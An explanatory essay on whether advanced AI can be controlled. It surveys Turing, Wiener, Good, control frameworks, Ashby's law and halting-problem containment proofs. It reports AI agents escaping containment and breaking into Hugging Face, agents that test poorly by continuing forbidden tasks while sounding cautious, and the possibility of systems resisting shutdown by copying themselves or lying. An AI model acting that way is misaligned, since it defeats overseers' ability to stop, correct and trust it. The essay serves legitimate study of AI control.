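# Whether Transformative AI Can Be Controlled, and What That Means for Its Near-Term and Long-Run Impacts

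## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote of artificial intelligence (AI) that "the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it", whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The first part raises a political question about which people, companies or governments decide what AI systems do. The second raises a technical question about whether anyone will be able to direct, correct and stop such systems once they exceed human abilities. The four writers were Stephen Hawking, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading textbook on AI; and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

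The sentence appears about two-thirds of the way through a short opinion article that The Independent, a British newspaper, published on 1 May 2014 under a headline beginning "Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'". The four used *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas, to argue that highly intelligent machines should not be treated as mere science fiction. In the near term, they wrote, militaries were considering weapons that choose and eliminate targets on their own. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. In the longer term, they saw no physical law preventing machines from computing better than human brains, and such machines might repeatedly improve their own design. The resulting machines could outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, manipulate political leaders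 and develop weapons that people cannot understand.

The next sentence, about control, divides three stages into short term and long term without making clear where the economic disruption of the middle stage belongs. The article does not define control or argue for this division. It argues instead that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the subject. One of the four institutes it names is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, CSER's notice of the article, lists Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as the centre's advisers. The sentence is a summary by well-informed advocates, and the argument for it has to come from elsewhere.

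Hawking kept to the same two worries. On 19 October 2016 he spoke at the launch of another Cambridge centre, and the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* takes its title from his remark that powerful AI would be one or the other. According to the news report *Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity, warns Stephen Hawking*, the dangers he listed included autonomous weapons and new ways to "oppress the many", both of which come from the people who hold the technology. He also warned of a danger that exists whoever holds it, which is that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours.

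### Turing, Wiener and Good

The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century, before electronic computers existed, that machines might take control of mankind. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) described a simple machine that people would educate like a child. A schoolmaster would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and a mechanic who suspected a fault could return it to an earlier state. Turing did not expect this kind of control to last. He thought the machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain how they would do it. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from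 1951, in which Turing supposed that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained why the off switch might fail. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with the checkers programs of his day. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them, and so, he wrote, they already "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Wiener argued that a person controls a machine by watching what it does, judging the result and stepping in. If the machine works faster than the person can follow, the person won't know to switch it off until after the damage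 is done. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. He also gave the example of the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

If nobody can step in while a machine is acting, the outcome depends on the instructions it was given beforehand. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules even though the nation is destroyed.

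Wiener also argued from slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience, he wrote, "do not go together". This is the weakest part of his case, since he offered only a conjecture about clever Greek slaves and dull Roman masters, and a machine need not share a slave's motives. It is also the only part that depends on the machine being very intelligent. His arguments from speed and purpose apply, as he insisted, to machines that in no way surpass human intelligence. Wiener therefore found failures of control in the technology of 1960, whereas the 2014 paper treated controllability as a long-term question.

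I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the 2014 article its picture of machines that improve themselves. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the assertion that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. His argument then takes only a few steps. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. (Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the argument to an earlier paper by Good, from 1959.)

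Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the passage often leave out this condition, as Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we...* points out. Without it, the benefit sounds unconditional. The condition is also peculiar, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and so would have to trust its advice before they could check it.

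Good had already considered who should control such a machine. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one, "under the control of the United Nations", since several might come into conflict. His guess for the date was 1978. In 1965, he made control a condition for the same machine. We can ask both who controls a system and whether it can be controlled, and the 2014 sentence tends to hide this by assigning one question to each period.

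### Three names for advanced AI

Good's ultraintelligent machine corresponds to what writers now call superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broader category that includes superintelligence. It covers any AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, even if it is no better than a competent person at most of them.

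Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes AI's effect on the world, whereas AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do. A set of specialised systems might transform society by automating most of industry and laboratory science, even if none of them could hold a conversation or run a company. Conversely, an AGI could leave society much as it was for years if it cost more to run than the people it might replace.

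Hawking and his co-authors used none of these terms precisely. They wrote "AI" for both the autonomous weapons of the near term and the self-improving machine of the far future, so the word "it" in their sentence has to cover both. A targeting system is a tool with a narrow range of action, so success in controlling one is poor evidence that anyone could control a machine that can out-invent every human researcher.

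### What "short-term" and "long-term" can mean

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are also ambiguous. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers on AI and society use them and found that the distinction conflates several things. For example, one author they cite defines near-term issues by date (society is "grappling with" them today) but long-term issues by capability (they arise when AI is much more advanced). Prunkl and Whittlestone propose replacing the single distinction with four dimensions, each of them a spectrum.

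| Dimension | Near-term end | Long-term end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems that exist now | Much more advanced AI systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | Effects that researchers understand fairly well | Uncertain and speculative effects |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Effects that may be particularly large |

An issue can be near-term on one dimension and long-term on another. The algorithms that police forces already use to predict crime are near-term in capabilities, but they would be long-term in impacts if the injustices they perpetuate led to an inequality that later generations could not undo. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise that possibility about current algorithmic systems as a question and do not claim to have shown it. They argue that researchers who equate long-term effects with advanced AI will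 not think to ask it. The reverse is also possible, since an accident with a far more advanced system could have effects that last only a week.

Their "impacts" dimension covers both when an effect begins and how long it lasts, which the 2014 claim requires us to keep separate. An effect that begins tomorrow may last for centuries, while one that begins in 2100 may be gone by 2101.

This kind of confusion has already sidetracked at least one debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, a signatory of the 2014 article, answered that Bostrom's case did not assume an early date. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable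 it was to work on the risk now.

The 2014 sentence can be read in three ways. First, it could be a forecast that who controls AI will matter soon, and whether anyone can control it will matter decades later. That forecast has aged badly if the developers are any guide, since by 2026 leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, the step that Good's explosion requires. Second, the sentence could be about capability, so that who controls AI matters for existing systems and whether anyone can control it matters for superhuman ones, whenever they arrive. This reading fits the article best, because the lines just before the sentence concern machines with superhuman intelligence. Third, the sentence could be a claim about lasting effects. But a government could use controllable AI to entrench itself for centuries, an outcome writers call lock-in, and that lasting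 effect would depend on who was in control.

### Two propositions

"Depends on" is loose as well. If it means only that control is one factor among many, hardly anyone would disagree. The claim becomes interesting, and open to test, when it names the main factor. With that reading, and with capability and duration separated from the calendar, it comes to two propositions:

- Near-term proposition: where people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, the effects felt within years turn mainly on who holds that power. The same system in other hands would have markedly different effects.
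- Long-run proposition: where AI is far more capable than people, the effects that last for many generations turn mainly on whether anyone can direct, correct and stop it. If nobody can, it matters little who built it.

The near-term proposition would be doubtful if competition drove every company and government to use AI in much the same way, because a change of owner would then change little. It would also be doubtful if operators lost control of even those systems less capable than people, as Wiener expected, because then no one would control them. The long-run proposition has two parts that can fail separately. Controlling superhuman AI might turn out to be an ordinary engineering problem with an ordinary solution. Or control might be possible and the outcome might still vary enormously with who holds it, in which case the political question of who controls AI would still matter in the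 long run.

### The question in 2025 and 2026

Control is central to two recent public appeals, one of which involved Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists reach a consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports it. Russell and Wilczek signed. Hawking, who wrote with the three of them in 2014, had died in 2018. The list later grew to more than 50,000 names, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

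The statement makes controllability a condition for building the machine at all, whereas in 2014 it was an unknown on which the future depended. The statement gives no definition of "controllably" and no test for when a consensus exists. Its supporters also disagree about whether the condition could ever be met. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the actor Stephen Fry as saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people can neither understand nor control. That does not follow from the definition, which concerns performance at cognitive tasks, and setting terms for lifting a prohibition makes more sense if control is at least possible. In the same release, Russell more carefully describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denies that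 it is a ban in the usual sense.

The definition of what would be prohibited also varies slightly. The release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's context paragraph uses "essentially all". A system that outperformed everyone at three-quarters of these tasks would meet the release's definition but not the statement's.

The other appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", is a letter of 28 July 2026 signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the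 technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories were a small minority of staff, though they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. One tally that thezvi cites, based on LinkedIn headcounts, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

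The signatories' worry about control is closer to Wiener's than to Turing's. In their view, people lose control because development outruns their understanding, and the remedy is more time. The letter also discusses control over the pace of development, which the 2014 sentence leaves out. The signatories write that every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so at present nobody controls the pace, even if someone controls a given system. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in a comment on signing, concluded that democratic processes should set the pace rather than individual laboratories.

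Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the institutes that the 2014 article recommended, welcomed the letter's sentence on control but attacked its remedies. He objected that talk of security measures and stronger oversight makes the problem look solvable with normal techniques, when no human security measure would hold against machines that improve themselves. His objection matters for the long-run proposition because more time helps only if there is a method of control to find.

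Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory, was blunter by September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend.) That summer, OpenAI's own agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though OpenAI knew who was supposed to control them.

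## What do writers mean by controlling AI?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI lost control of a set of AI systems. Hugging Face, which had never controlled the agents, lost control of an outcome, the security of its own network. Writers use "control" in both senses, and also for human control over the course of civilisation. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020), for example, mentions the fear that AI systems may "end the era of human control on planet Earth".

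People can have control in one of these senses and lack it in another. Wiener's bottle manufacturer controlled his machine, since he could have switched it off any day, but he did not control the outcome. Conversely, a town that runs its waterworks by hand can secure its water supply without controlling any AI system, as long as no AI system interferes.

Most writing on controlling AI starts from the AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out that writers often imply people who lose control of AI systems will also lose their ability to shape the world, without explaining how this would happen. This connection needs an argument, because a chatbot can ignore its instructions without doing noticeable harm.

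### Control over an AI system

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, separates four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, describes a different response for each kind:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes the command almost literally.
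- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road. It still follows the command, but with some common sense.
- Aligned control: the car infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car waits for no command. It stops at a gym because, by its own estimate, the passenger would benefit from a workout.

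Further down the list, the car makes more of the decisions. Under delegated control it makes all of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that the AI is then in control. He finds no point on this scale satisfactory. A machine that obeys people isn't safe, because they sometimes give contradictory or malevolent orders, and a machine that overrules them for their own good isn't under their control. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

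The two middle cases weaken this dilemma. A car that pulls onto the shoulder obeys its passenger and is safer than one that brakes in traffic. Yampolskiy answers that partial safety has no value when a mistake could end humanity. But that answer applies only to machines powerful enough to cause such a mistake, and he agrees that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

The car example is about how a machine interprets an order. It leaves out what the passenger can do if the car misbehaves. In *Control Inversion*, an essay whose subtitle begins *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, requires five properties for what he calls meaningful human control:

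- Comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it does not cross.
- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

This standard is demanding, since an operator with a working off switch but no understanding of the system would have only one of the five properties. Other authors use the word more narrowly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension and instruction as separate abilities, and reserves "control" for the ability to retain or regain control of a situation when people can't understand or instruct the system by the normal means. That definition is circular, but it captures something the car example misses, which is that the "unplug"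 channel overrides every other instruction.

Control also depends on timing. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that people often confuse control with oversight. In their usage, control takes place before or while a system operates, so a committee that reviews an AI system's decisions a month later does not control it. Aguirre illustrates the problem of an operator who is present but too slow by imagining a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive lives through one week, the staff do almost a year of work. The executive still has full formal power to override their decisions, but will mostly learn of them after they have taken effect.

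How much control an off switch provides depends on the circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. In *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, Aguirre likewise suggests that people may one day be no more able to turn off AI systems than social media or the internet. He adds that a capable system with goals of its own might resist, for example by copying itself or lying. Dependence, unlike resistance, comes from how people use a system, so it could develop even around quite ordinary software. This is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and technology. A person in the chain of decisions provides control only if they have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond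 and a workable way to step in.

### Setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control in terms of people's goals before they consider AI. For them, someone is in control if they can choose goals that are "plausibly attainable" but would not come about anyway, and can reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody wants. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A person who plans to live on lottery winnings isn't in control either, because a win would be luck.

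Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goal an entity, which may be a person, a company, a country or even a loose community of researchers. An entity's system is whatever it uses to pursue its goal. An AI can be part of an entity's system, and they are willing to treat it as an entity too if it behaves as though it had goals of its own. They take no position on whether it is conscious.

In an older definition, from Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about the states of the world that A desires. This definition takes A's desires as given. Chin and colleagues also require that the controlling entity be able to choose and change its goals. This matters because an AI system could shape people's desires, so that they got everything they wanted but had no say in what they wanted.

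One of four requirements for being in control is the ability to set goals and reset them when they fail. Goals range from daily operations up to broad strategic aims, with ideals above them all. A rejected job applicant can change a low-level goal by sending more applications, or a much higher one by retiring early. Someone who can do neither has lost some control, even if nothing physically stops them.

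The entity's system must also have a working control loop, in which it senses the relevant part of the world, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again to find out what the intervention changed. In Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia, the loop breaks at the sensing step. Chin and colleagues add that whoever makes the decisions must have a good model of the environment, and they cite a theorem by Conant and Ashby in support. The theorem doesn't fully support this claim because, according to Brcic and Yampolskiy, it applies to optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. People may therefore be able to control a machine that they understand only roughly, though this argument doesn't establish how rough their understanding can be.

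The system needs requisite variety, which means enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A heater lacks this capacity if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year, however powerful the heater is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and only the second counts, so power that a heater never uses does not add to its requisite variety.

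Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company relies on drivers to steer its trucks. The drivers have goals of their own, and the company shapes what they do through routes, rules and bonuses. Their goals have to fit the company's only where they affect its work, so the company can ignore a driver's wish to learn the guitar. This requirement trades off against variety. A driver with more discretion can find a way around a closed road, but can also do things the company doesn't want. Anyone who gives an AI agent wider permissions to make it more useful faces the same problem.

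### Ashby's law, worked with numbers

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published his law of requisite variety in 1956. According to the law, the number of different responses a controller has limits how far it can narrow the range of outcomes. Suppose a controller faces six kinds of disturbance and has three possible responses, A, B and C. Each combination of disturbance and response leads to one of six outcomes, labelled p to u in the table.

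| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | t | r |
| 2 | q | u | s |
| 3 | r | p | t |
| 4 | s | q | u |
| 5 | t | r | p |
| 6 | u | s | q |

The law assumes that if the controller gives the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ. No outcome therefore appears twice in the same column of the table. With three columns, one for each response, any outcome can appear at most three times, so the controller cannot produce the same outcome against all six disturbances. It can get p, for example, against disturbances 1, 3 and 5 but not against 2, 4 or 6. It can limit the outcomes to two, p and q, by choosing A against disturbances 1 and 2, B against 3 and 4, and C against 5 and 6.

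In general, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses:

outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses = 6 ÷ 3 = 2

The controller would need six responses to guarantee p every time. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as proven assuming perfect information and infinite speed. Both assumptions make the controller's task easier, since a real controller may misread the disturbance or respond too late.

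The law does not establish that people could never control a machine with a larger repertoire than their own, because it counts only differences that matter to the goal. If p and q are equally acceptable, three responses are enough. In an example that Chin and colleagues use, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, because the shepherd cares where the flock goes and not where each sheep steps. The assumption about columns can also fail. Cutting the power to a machine may have the same effect whatever the machine was doing, in which case that one response would replace many others. Control therefore depends largely on whether a shutdown would still work against a very capable system, which is one of the points at issue in the proposed proofs that such systems are uncontrollable.

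### Who is in control, and of what

In Chin and colleagues' account, control always depends on who holds it and on the level of the goal. They write it as a function that takes a goal and a system and returns yes or no. The same entity may control a system for one goal but not for another, even if one of the goals serves the other. For example, a delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time but not how a driver takes a corner.

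One of their examples shows how much the choice of entity matters. They say Google DeepMind is in control insofar as it makes real progress towards its long-term goal of building AGI. Someone who believes that AGI would end human rule could agree and still hold that humanity is losing control because of the same work. The 2014 article's question of whether AI "can be controlled at all" is therefore incomplete without specifying who would control AI and what goal they could reach.

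People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts and research journals that receive more AI-generated fake evidence and fake papers than they can process. The courts become less able to reach their goals, although no AI has taken control of them. Gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people, would be the same kind of loss on a far larger scale.

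Some theorists would reject this approach for society at large. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who call control a collapsing "fantasy" and argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. On a similar view, humanity can't lose control of its future because it never had it. Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's alternative, observing how a system works and shaping the conditions around it, is close to what they themselves mean by control. The reply is fair, but it makes control of a civilisation a matter of degree, so anyone who claims that AI would take that control away should say how much people have now.

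A more serious weakness is that the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" in the definition depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. A population that had learned to want very little might then count as in control. Chin and colleagues can answer that AI damages people's ability to set goals when it lures them into replacing productive goals with unproductive ones. But their framework doesn't specify who decides which goals are productive.

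### Control and alignment

Chin and colleagues treat alignment as one part of control, while other writers treat the two as separate properties of an AI system. A forum post, *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"*, compares them to safety at a motor race. Alignment corresponds to whether the driver cares about the bystanders or would risk their lives to win, and control corresponds to whether the organisers have installed any protection. A considerate driver on an unprotected track may never hurt anyone, but the bystanders' safety then depends entirely on the driver's character.

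Li, Feng and Sun (2026) define this distinction technically in *Position*, which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability. They use "alignment" to mean shaping what a system does by default. A system is controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it works normally without them. They list five requirements for controllability. Higher-priority commands must override ordinary tasks (authority), and a stop signal must halt the activity, including any attempt to continue it by another route (interruptibility). The controls must bind the system during use, not just influence its training (runtime enforceability). They must still hold many steps later (persistence), and people must be able to inspect afterwards what happened (auditability).

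Li and colleagues tested AI agents on risky tasks with explicit restrictions, and the agents often carried on despite them. Added safeguards helped only a little. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and added some cautious language but kept working towards the forbidden result, so its writing made it seem safer than it was. The tests support the claim that an agent that behaves well by default will not necessarily obey a stop signal. As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose a separate layer that checks each action before it takes effect, but the tests do not cover this layer, and they present it only as a design target.

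One objection is that a perfectly aligned system would stop when told to, so controllability is just alignment done properly. Li and colleagues answer that people need control most when alignment is imperfect or uncertain. Their answer is convincing for current agents, because engineers can block an agent's access to a tool whatever the agent is inclined to do, but it becomes less convincing as systems grow more capable. If a system could get around any external barrier, people could stop it only if it was disposed to let them, so its controllability would depend on its alignment.

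### Whether control over AI is always good

Most of these writers assume that more control over AI is better. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned this in 2022. According to Chin and colleagues, he holds that control can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile, and that its value depends on what is being controlled. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people is not, most clearly in the case of slavery, so some forms of control over AI might also be bad. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

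The disagreement is partly about what sort of thing an AI system is. If it is a tool, controlling it is more like self-control, because the tool extends what its user can do. If it could have interests of its own, the comparison with slavery has some force. Wiener used slavery to argue that people could not keep very intelligent machines subservient, whereas Nyholm questions whether they should. Nyholm's doubt applies mainly to control over AI systems, and much less to people keeping control of their food supply or their courts, which is the kind of control that Chin and colleagues set out to protect.

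### Four framings

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes AI as something that people own and control, like any other technology. If he is right, the only serious question is who controls AI, not whether anyone can. His description fits a tic-tac-toe program and many commercial products. But ownership is a legal relation that did not prevent OpenAI's agents from escaping, and it does not imply any of Aguirre's five properties.

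Stuart Russell thinks control depends on design. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a "standard model" of AI in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This leads to the problem Wiener raised, that the objective may not be what people really want. Russell proposes instead a machine that learns what people want by observing them. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that a good enough solution "seems to be feasible but not easy". Russell also expected commercial pressure to help, because a domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would put its whole industry out of business. His optimism about what designers could do does not extend to what companies are doing. In an endorsement on the website for Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, he calls creating AGI "suicidal".

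Yampolskiy and Aguirre argue that people will not be able to control AI once it is superintelligent. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) says the danger comes from a system that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, as humans do. He wants AI to remain a tool that lacks at least one of the three. In *Control Inversion* he argues that a country or company that won the race to superintelligence would not possess it for long, if at all. Winning would only decide "who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". He allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if people formally verified the systems and expanded their abilities gradually and with extreme care, but he says this would require reversing almost all current priorities. He and Russell therefore disagree little in practice. Yampolskiy goes further and argues that full control of advanced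 AI is impossible.

The remaining framing treats talk of machines escaping human control as a distraction from the people and companies who control AI now. Müller supplies part of the case for this view. He complains that the press often treats the ethics of AI as being about what future technology will bring, although he doesn't dismiss the long-term fear and discusses it in a separate section. Writing about the large companies that collect personal data, he concludes, "We have lost control." By "we" he means users, who can't avoid having their data collected or find out what happens to it; the companies that profit from those systems haven't lost control.

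## Can a system far more capable than people be controlled at all?

Yampolskiy and Russell disagree partly about how much control would be enough. The most formal arguments on Yampolskiy's side are proofs that perfect control is impossible, but they don't show how close to perfect people could get.

### The halting-problem argument

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) assume the most favourable case, in which people have already written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of rules against harming humans. They then ask whether anyone could guarantee that a superintelligent machine would follow those rules.

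Their negative answer rests on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Turing proved that no general procedure can take any program and any input and always say correctly which of the two will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker, a procedure that takes a program and its input and answers "harmful" or "harmless". They show in five steps that no perfect harm-checker can exist:

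1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker, which always finishes and is right about every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without touching the outside world, and then runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and harms nobody.
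4. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if and only if T halts, so anyone who gives HaltHarm to the harm-checker will learn from the answer whether T halts.
5. The harm-checker would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program a general-purpose computer can run and could take at least one harmful action. A related result, Rice's theorem, shows that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. They conclude from this that people might not even be able to tell whether a machine was superintelligent.

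The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. An ordinary laptop connected to something dangerous satisfies the same assumptions. So does a person, since Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that someone with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. By the same reasoning, no procedure could predict in every case whether a clerk following written instructions will do harm, yet employers still hire clerks. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, though people are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They also admit that computability theory cannot answer whether people could be equally confident about a superintelligence.

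The usual reply is that people could build only programs they can prove safe, so they wouldn't need to judge every possible program. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that is always right and always gives an answer, but it allows one that is always right and sometimes answers "can't tell". If people ran only the programs such a checker cleared, they would never run a harmful one, though they would also have to give up many harmless ones. Engineers already do this on a small scale through formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program meets its specification.

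Alfonseca and colleagues reject this reply because, they say, formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and would take the state of the world as its input. They may well be right, especially since nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. But this argument is about what engineers can do now, so it is weaker than the claim that containment is impossible in principle.

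An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows that people can settle a finite set of cases without a general method. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols before halting of any program its size, and no general method can identify busy beavers. The record for programs with five working states dates from 1989 and stands at 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, there were still about 40 rival programs that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a computer-checked proof that no five-state program that halts runs longer than the 1989 champion. The six-state case is far harder, though, and a superintelligence would be vastly more complicated than any of these programs.

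The proof also covers only prediction before a program runs. HaltHarm does no damage until it reaches the harmful routine, so a supervisor who could recognise and block that routine would not need to know whether T halts. A superintelligence might disguise a harmful action or find a way around the block, but the theorem does not show whether it could. Brcic and Yampolskiy also read the result narrowly, as a limit on recognising a machine's harmful intent ahead of time. They conclude that deductive impossibility results like this one rule out only 100% guarantees.

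### Yampolskiy's arguments

Yampolskiy offers his own argument against explicit control, in which a machine follows commands literally. Suppose someone gives such a machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has not followed the order. He argues that the machine is out of control either way. He models this argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and Gödel's use of self-reference in his incompleteness theorem. He distinguishes the order from "draw a four-sided triangle", which a machine simply cannot carry out.

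This shows only that no machine can obey every order that a person can put into words, which is a very weak conclusion. A machine that ignored this one order and followed all the others would still do everything its operators had any use for. Armies function even though a recruit can't obey the order "Disobey!" either. In their later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy accept most of this. They say that the proof holds "under degenerate conditions" and applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. They call for more research on the other forms of control, which the paradox does not rule out.

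Yampolskiy's argument about delegated control, in which the machine decides for itself what is best for people, is more substantial. He directs it at a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yampolskiy argues that a machine serving the wishes of this imagined, much-improved humanity would not be serving ours. We would object if it suddenly replaced our values with theirs, and those values might even be fatal to us if, for instance, the improved humanity came to believe that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. He says that an adviser with the same values as ours would not be much use and one with better values would have to impose them, so humanity "is either protected or respected, but not both".

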